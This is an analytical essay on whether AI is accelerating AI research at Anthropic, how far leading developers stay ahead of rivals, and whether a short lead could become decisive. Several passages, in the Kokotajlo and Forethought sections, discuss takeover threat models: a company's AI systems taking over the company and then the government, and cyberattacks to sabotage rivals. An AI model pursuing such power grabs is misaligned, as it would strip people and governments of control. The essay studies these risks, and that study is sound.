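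The best evidence on whether the loop has already started comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and unreleased models' test scores. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

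METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the doubling of Anthropic's pace (range 1.3 to 3) as a subjective judgment based on all this evidence. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released.

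The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its range implies. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's index understates the company's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

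Having ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would be nearly ten months of the extra year's progress. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

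Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic heavily redacted the evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

The result surprised METR, which had expected diminishing returns to prevent a marked acceleration unless some other input grew enormously. In the standard model, if λ is 0.4, doubling the pace of progress takes 5.7 times as much research labour, so Anthropic would have needed AI to do the work of several times its existing research staff.

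### How much more do researchers get done?

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated an even larger gain, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. With λ at 0.4, 12 times the labour would make progress 2.7 times as fast, which is within METR's range. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

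METR's earlier research is a good reason for this caution. In a trial between February and June 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools. METR began another trial that August with newer tools, but so many developers refused to work without AI that the results became unreliable (METR, 2026). The developers who dropped out may well have been those who benefited most from AI.

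In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, while the median reported speed was 3 times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate the benefit.

Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about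 quality is doubtful when AI writes most of the code. The evidence supports a substantial benefit from AI but isn't enough to determine how large it is.

METR's main estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on less tidy work may have been slower, as Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest. But METR lists reasons why its estimate may be too low: a few growth rates had risen further in recent months, and Anthropic's index has sometimes understated growth in practical effects.

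### Has the pace stepped up once, or is it compounding?

A doubling in the speed of AI progress could be a single step or the start of a runaway. If it is a single step, what used to take two years will take one from then on. But suppose every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed again. The first two years' worth would take one year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, so the whole runaway would take no more than two years.

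In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's data can't establish that it does, because they show one change of slope, around October 2025, and only about a year of progress since.

A one-time speedup also has a plausible explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have gotten the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning later. Coding agents can't explain OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't yet good enough in 2024 to help much.

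dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers another reading. The data fit fairly well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On this view, some of METR's doubling was a one-time gain from a bigger model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had suggested something similar in spring 2026, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and was probably about five times as large.

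METR partly agrees with these explanations, since it also thinks causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. METR and its critics disagree mainly about what has kept progress fast since then. METR saw internal evidence that the critics didn't, which gives its judgment some extra weight, but nostalgebraist's comparison with OpenAI is a good reason not to treat the 80% as settled. Anthropic's progress should now continue in a straight line if reinforcement learning caused a single step, but should keep getting faster, even without faster growth in compute, if the loop is compounding.

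Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces a more capable model. He takes METR's report as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for an explosion once research is fully automated. This seems right, because an AI can help a great deal with research without producing a successor that helps by an even larger factor.

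Anthropic has promised additional precautions if AI makes the company's overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already reached that threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic's models had reached it by November.

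### How close is AI to doing the whole job?

Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's research work. If that work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would therefore have to come from AI helping people with work they still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

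Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI's goal is to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning. But extrapolating the share of research that is automated is risky, because companies are likely to automate the easiest work first. The last tenth of the work could take longer to automate than the first nine tenths, and the simple calculation shows that automating it matters as much as automating all the rest.

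Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) looked for such gaps by giving six recent models tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work and grading the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

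On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could be especially harmful in a feedback loop, because an AI that can't recognise work better than its own has trouble deciding which changes to keep.

Agents have also had trouble producing complete research papers. In trials known as shadow evaluations, AI agents wrote two papers, and reviewers rejected both. This is weak evidence, since good human researchers often have papers rejected too. If reviewers accepted a quarter of all papers, they would reject both of two average papers 56% of the time.

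These results are compatible with *TasteVal*, in which Opus 5.5 beat experts at choosing experiments for tasks other people had set. A complete research project also involves choosing a worthwhile question, noticing a surprising result and deciding when the work is good enough. AI can already speed up many of the steps between these decisions, but the kind of explosion Davidson and Houlden describe requires it to make the decisions reliably as well.

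### Smooth but very fast

Even if the loop runs away, progress needn't jump suddenly. In the standard model, the growth rate depends on the current value of *A*, so software has to pass through every intermediate level, along a smooth curve that keeps getting steeper. The loop does contain a threshold, because a small rise in *r* past 1 makes each doubling take less time than the last instead of more. But near the threshold, the time changes very little from one doubling to the next, so it would take many doublings for the difference to become obvious.

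Infrequent releases could still make this progress look like a jump to outsiders. In the earlier case, where the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 81% as long as the one before, software doubles eight times in the first 4.3 years and another 3.3 times in the next six months. If a developer released models only twice a year, its next model would then improve on the last by as much as 3.3 years of progress at the original pace, even though its internal progress had been smooth.

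Progress could still jump when AI takes over the last research tasks that humans do. If AI suddenly learned to do the final 10% of research, research could go from ten times its original speed to the maximum speed the available chips allow.

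## How far ahead have leading developers been, and why do rivals catch up?

A company whose AI research speeds up will pull far ahead only if its rivals can't follow. Since GPT-4, no company has stayed far ahead of all the others for long on public measures. The best open-weight and Chinese models have been further behind the leader, mostly by four to eight months.

### How long leaders have stayed in front

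GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The lead passed between companies less often than this suggests, because developers frequently overtook their own models. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from the company's own o1-mini, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row, from September 2024 to March 2025. OpenAI led again, by Epoch AI's scores, from its release of o3 in April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November.

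A company can stay in first place for seven months without being seven months ahead. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150, xAI's Grok 4 had already scored 147.4, a gap of about two months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Epoch AI also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, so some of the changes may be due to measurement error.

A company can also catch up from far behind. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored only 133 in Epoch AI's data, and Meta released nothing better for a year. OpenAI had passed that level in September 2024, so by the spring of 2026 Meta was about 19 months behind. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, just below the 155.3 of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

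### Open-weight and Chinese models

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date when the frontier had not been clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. It treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these samples. This standard is generous to open models, and the gap grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright. The average gap in ability was 8 points, which the frontier gains in about seven months.

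Between 2023 and late 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI counted models as equal if their scores were within one point. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The gap seems not to have closed by spring 2026. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released that April, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150 that GPT-5 had scored more than eight months earlier. The Chinese and open-weight figures mostly cover the same models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

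In computer security, the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

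### Why measures of the same gap disagree

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% on one leaderboard in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9% for May and 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported around 3%. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a gap of 28%.

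The gap is unlikely to have grown ninefold in under two months. A percentage depends on where the scale starts, which is often arbitrary. GPT-4 scores 16% lower than GPT-5 on the public version of the ECI and 40% lower on the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, though both scales come from the same method. A percentage also doesn't show how many months the follower needs to catch up.

The choice of tests matters too. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a gap of about two months. These are some of CAISI's results, with OpenAI's best model of the time for comparison:

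| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

Scores on the first two tests are near the maximum, and DeepSeek's model did much worse on the two that aren't public. Epoch AI reports a similar pattern for open-weight models in general, and suggests their developers may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks.

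The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that Artificial Analysis found a roughly constant gap while CAISI found a widening one. This caution is reasonable, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and its estimate of an eight-month gap is close to what Epoch AI's scores imply for Kimi K2.6.

Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 and was soon third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on users' votes, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated how far behind it was in several ways:

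| Method | Artificial Analysis | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Compare Kimi K3 with American models of similar score | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Compare the two countries' trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

Agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. In advanced mathematics, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The ECI estimate is less certain because scaling01 had to calculate Kimi K3's score from early results.

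These four figures measure how long ago American models were at Kimi K3's level. The time lead, however, depends on how long the follower will need to catch up. The two are equal if both sides keep improving at the same steady pace, but the time lead is longer if the leader has recently sped up. scaling01 projected from the ECI trends that Chinese developers would need about 9 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview.

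The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. It looks smallest just after the follower releases a model and just before the leaders release theirs. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that by mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen from third place to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

### How rivals catch up

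Developers learn a great deal from published work. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies that release open-weight models share even more, since others can build on the model itself. The Decoder reports that Cursor, an American company, based its coding model on a Chinese open-weight one. Leading companies now keep more of their methods to themselves. Anthropic said it made cuts to METR's report partly to avoid giving others a roadmap.

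People also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the company that ended GPT-4's long lead. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research finding that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one six years later. Qian also puts salaries at Chinese AI companies at roughly an eighth of those at American ones. Staff moves therefore probably do more to keep American companies close to one another than to help Chinese companies catch up, although even a few well-placed people can carry important ideas.

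Shared suppliers also help rivals catch up. When Nvidia makes a better chip, every developer that can buy it benefits. US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to these chips, but those companies can still buy specialised training data. This data is increasingly useful because developers now do much more of their training after pretraining. Qian quotes an estimate that this later training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and a projection of 55% by late 2026.

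A developer can also learn directly from a rival's stronger model through distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced US models in this way.

It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped rivals catch up. According to scaling01, models that depend on it should be weakest in areas such as hacking, where American companies' safeguards block many answers. Some results fit this prediction. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding benchmarks, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI also found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws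 in the Chrome browser.

However, heavy training for coding benchmarks, without any distillation, would produce much the same pattern. AISI's tests can't show whether a model fails on the networks because it is bad at hacking or because it loses track of a long plan. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open models' overall gap in security is also not much wider than their gap on the ECI, so the evidence supports the prediction only modestly.

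Followers also benefit just from knowing that something works. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve a model, only one works, and each takes two months to test. A leader trying them in random order will need 11 months on average, while a rival that learns which one worked needs only two. Even a vague announcement can save time by ruling out some of the ten. This advantage disappears once the follower catches up, which helps explain why rivals often get close to a leader without going far past it.

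### Hanson's many small pieces

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson gave a more general reason to expect leads to stay small. He argued that minds and economies get most of their power from a vast number of small, useful pieces of knowledge, not from a few deep principles. No single team can discover more than a tiny share of these pieces, so a company that keeps to itself will fall behind companies that buy from, copy and trade with one another.

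One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early forms of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped that better tools would help his team make even better tools. The ideas were very valuable, but his team never pulled far ahead, and most of the benefit went to other people.

Yudkowsky replied that a good enough learning system wouldn't need to trade for its knowledge piece by piece, just as humans didn't overtake chimpanzees by trading with them. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could exchange what they had learned, since each would store it in its own way. If so, a leader might have little to gain from trade, and its rivals might find little to copy.

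Language models give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The models' knowledge comes from text that many millions of people wrote, which is close to Hanson's picture. But developers train them on all this text with one fairly simple method, and haven't had to assemble a mind from parts made by hundreds of companies, which is closer to Yudkowsky's. Hanson has been more accurate about leads so far. Models with different designs can learn from each other through distillation because they all read and write ordinary text, which avoids the obstacle Yudkowsky described.

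Hanson's argument may apply less well in future, because it implies small leads only if the pieces of useful knowledge are spread among many owners. Every developer can read most of the public internet, but what a model learns by practising inside one company belongs to that company. If thousands of AIs doing research in one data centre made millions of small discoveries, useful knowledge would still come in many small pieces, but one company would own a large share of them.

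### Stronger models behind closed doors

Public rankings include only models that outsiders can test. If a leader keeps its models private for longer than its rival does, the public gap will be too small:

true gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the public gap is four months, and the leader waits three months before releasing a model while the follower waits one, the true gap is six months. If both wait equally long, the public gap equals the true gap.

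Some release delays have lasted months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave the model only to selected organisations, and the public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, but scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures and got 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The best public model in late February, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. If the February version of Mythos Preview was already as good as the one Anthropic announced, which isn't certain, Anthropic was more than four points ahead, or nearly four months at the usual pace of progress. No public model reached 161 until Fable 5, three and a half months after Anthropic's employees got access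 to Mythos Preview.

Government action lengthened some of the delays. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes both cases. While a model stays private, rivals can't train their own models on its answers (distillation), so restricting access could slow them down as well as hide the gap.

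These delays probably make America's lead over China larger than public scores suggest. American companies test their models more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the gap. Kimi K3 fell to ninth place within two months, which also suggests that American companies had stronger models nearly ready when it came out, although ordinary progress could explain part of that fall. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know little about them.

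Among American companies, the delays may largely cancel out. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which it must have been developing while Anthropic's model was still secret. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, less than two points below the estimate for Mythos Preview and well within that estimate's margin of error. Mythos Preview's lead would have looked about twice as large against GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's best public model in early April, which scored 157.7.

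Inside information could settle the matter, but METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it can't show how the company's unreleased models compare with those at OpenAI or Google. Independent testers may also have less access to new models in future. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI wouldn't get to test the two companies' new models. AISI has since published results for two of OpenAI's models, but by then Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model in one month.

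## When would a short lead become a decisive one?

The leading developers have mostly been weeks or a few months apart. At the recent pace of progress, such a lead gives a company little more than a somewhat better product. If progress became much faster, a lead of the same length could give it a much larger advantage, even if no model jumped above the trend.

### Four months at ten times the speed

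At the recent pace of progress, a follower four months behind the leader trails by about 5 points on the Epoch index. If progress became ten times as fast and the follower were still four months behind, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace, or about 47 points. For comparison, GPT-4 came out 39 months before Claude Fable 5.

But the follower may fall more than four months behind. Suppose the leader speeds up first because its AI starts to do most of its research. Each month, the leader makes ten months of progress at the old pace while the follower makes one, so the gap grows by nine months. The gap stops growing when the follower speeds up too.

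| When the follower speeds up | Gap in ability, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 4 | 12 days |
| One month later | 13 | 1.3 months |
| Two months later | 22 | 2.2 months |
| Four months later | 40 | 4 months |

A follower four months behind will speed up four months after the leader if it has to discover everything for itself, but it may speed up almost at once if it can read about the leader's methods or rent the leader's AI. In the second case, the gap in ability stays the same, but the faster pace shrinks the delay to 12 days. So how much a faster pace magnifies a lead depends mostly on how soon rivals get whatever made the leader faster.

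### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the usual lead between rivals. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country's lag ranged from one month for sending a person into space to 60 months for missiles whose warheads can hit separate targets. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if takeoff lasted months or years.

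One project can end up far ahead of another even when the two overlap. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a turning point, where it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. If the leader has a six-month head start, its rival is three months short of the turning point when the leader finishes. With a four-month head start, the rival is one month short. With a two-month head start, the rival is already past the turning point and finishes two months later.

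The lead therefore only has to outlast the final, steepest part of takeoff. On Bostrom's numbers, the leading American companies are probably too close together for one of them to gain a decisive lead. Chinese and open-weight models have mostly trailed by four to eight months, which could be enough if their developers learned nothing from the leader.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter, includes a reply from Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than everyone else put together. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That figure depends on the team's budget. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same output.

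A leader might gain a decisive advantage without matching the world's output. Readers of Grace's guide brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that local allies and disease had helped both men a great deal.

### Can a gradual takeoff have a winner?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He started from Christiano's own picture of the future, the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo argued that since that revolution began, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world, and gave the example of the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. At the faster speeds, a 30-year lead becomes a lead of about four months to three years, which technology projects often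 have.

The Gulf War gives the 30-year figure some support. According to Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, but it destroyed the Iraqi army with weapons that were 20 to 30 years ahead. But one of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that the United States had a similar lead in Afghanistan and still failed politically. The reader also thought the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because Europe in 1910 couldn't have supplied enough.

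Even if 30 years is the right figure, a four-month lead would be worth that much only if progress became 90 times as fast as before. At ten times the speed, it would be worth just over three years. Davidson and Houlden give about a 10% chance that a software explosion would produce ten or more years of AI progress in four months, which is at least 30 times the old speed. Even then, the leader would still have to turn that progress into weapons.

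Christiano replied that a company that kept its discoveries secret would fall behind companies that sold theirs and spent the money on chips and other people's technology. Kokotajlo thought investors or a government could support a secretive project for the few years it needed. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war, and that this could take less and less time as progress accelerated.

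Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 40 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a month, so it is four months behind. If everyone then finds ideas ten times as fast, the rival will gain 40 ideas in 12 days. The leader would need 400 secret ideas to stay four months ahead.

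He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road. The distance between them grows, but a car that set off three seconds behind stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the delay becomes much shorter.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that this correction overturns most of the original argument. But the correction depends on most progress being public, so it doesn't rule out a winner. He thought a single company would probably win if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He expected the company to gain control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company.

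### What would keep rivals behind

The leader would first have to keep its methods secret. This should get easier once AI does most of the research, because the perfectly loyal AI workers Bostrom describes would not join a rival or sell information. But products reveal a lot about how they were made. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how its results improved with more computing, was enough to make similar models much easier to build.

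Secrecy also conflicts with making money. A company that sells its best model earns more, but its rivals can then use the model for their own research or train on its answers. The company could avoid this by selling a slightly weaker version or by blocking requests for help with AI research. It could also sell access without revealing how the model works, as Google has sold access to its search engine for decades without revealing how it ranks results.

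A leader could use its income to buy chips, turning a temporary advantage in software into a longer one in hardware. Forethought suggests that a leader with better algorithms could outbid its rivals, since it would get more out of each chip, and that impressive demonstrations would attract investors. Suppose the leader and a rival start with equal compute, and the leader buys everything on sale until it has three times as much. If the rival can't buy more, it has to make up the difference with better algorithms, which would take about 13 months at the 2.8-fold yearly improvement used earlier.

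Research labour could have a larger effect than chips at first. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) estimates that thousands of people work on frontier AI research and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. It warns that this could turn modest leads into decisive ones. But as in the earlier example, the gap grows only until a rival automates its research too.

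The leader could also hold its rivals back directly. Forethought mentions lobbying for favourable regulation and sabotaging rivals' work with cyberattacks. If research were moving at ten times the usual pace, a rival whose work was stopped for one month would lose what would usually be ten months of progress. To carry out such an attack, the leader would need to be better at breaking into computers than its rivals were at defending theirs, but it wouldn't need to be superhuman at everything. Hacking is one of the abilities in which AI has recently improved fastest.

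These advantages reinforce one another. For example, a month of disruption gives the leader more time to buy chips, which run more AI researchers. Losing one advantage could undo the others, and secrecy looks like the hardest to keep.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead could become decisive without a war. Forethought considers an economy in which AI and robots do all the work, so that a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Its model gives a country's output after *t* years as

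*Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the country's output at the start and *k* is a constant. At any moment, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so the bigger economy always grows faster.

Suppose two groups of countries don't trade with or copy each other, and one starts with 60% of the world's output. If both grew at the same constant rate, its share would stay at 60%. In Forethought's model, growth accelerates, and the leading group's output heads towards infinity on a particular date. Its share of world output reaches 67% halfway to that date, 86% nine-tenths of the way there and 98% when a hundredth of the time remains. In reality, physical limits would stop this growth before that date, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

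Trade makes it harder for one country to do this alone. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and grow faster as a group, so it would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

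No country can make everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive. But if doing so reduced every country's output by two thirds, each country's share of world output would stay the same. A country that expected its economy to double every few months might accept a brief loss, or withdraw from trade gradually.

Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most from their AI by having it advise, say, a German manufacturer on how to build better robots in its existing plant. Germany would then have the new robots and the ability to make more. To prevent this, the US government would have to block a huge number of profitable sales. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* counters that leaks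 and spying would fall sharply once AI did the research, because no people would know the secrets. That may well be true of software, but anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it was made.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led group that restricts exports to authoritarian countries. The leader could then make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

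A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other equipment, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the equipment could double itself every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled once a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because a software explosion might produce far better AI before the company started building. It still considers it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

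### Rivals, governments and factories

Rivals that fall behind can pool what they know. If the leader does 30% of the important research and everyone else does the other 70% and shares the results, the others will together make discoveries more than twice as fast as the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that rivals would manage to cooperate this way. He noted that the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually overpower the first if they joined forces, but they seldom do. A large alliance would also have trouble keeping its discoveries from the leader. Christiano thought no special alliance was necessary, because ordinary trade already gives companies access to one another's technology.

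Governments are a bigger obstacle for a company. Christiano thought a company that became economically dominant was more likely to have its property seized than to conquer anyone. The US government has already made Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. But a government that takes over the leading company also gets its lead, which shifts the danger from the company to the country. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

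Physical production is slow, which gives everyone else some time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a new AI takes months, making a new generation of chips takes many months, and building chip factories takes years. If progress is ten times faster than normal, a leader that is four months ahead might have weapon designs that would normally be more than three years away, but it would have had only four months to build them. Making more chips would also involve other countries, because the chip industry depends on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Forethought therefore expects power to be most concentrated if software alone drives an intelligence explosion.

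Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* lists drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyber weapons as possible routes to military dominance. Drones need factories, but a cyber weapon could be ready as soon as the AI had written it.

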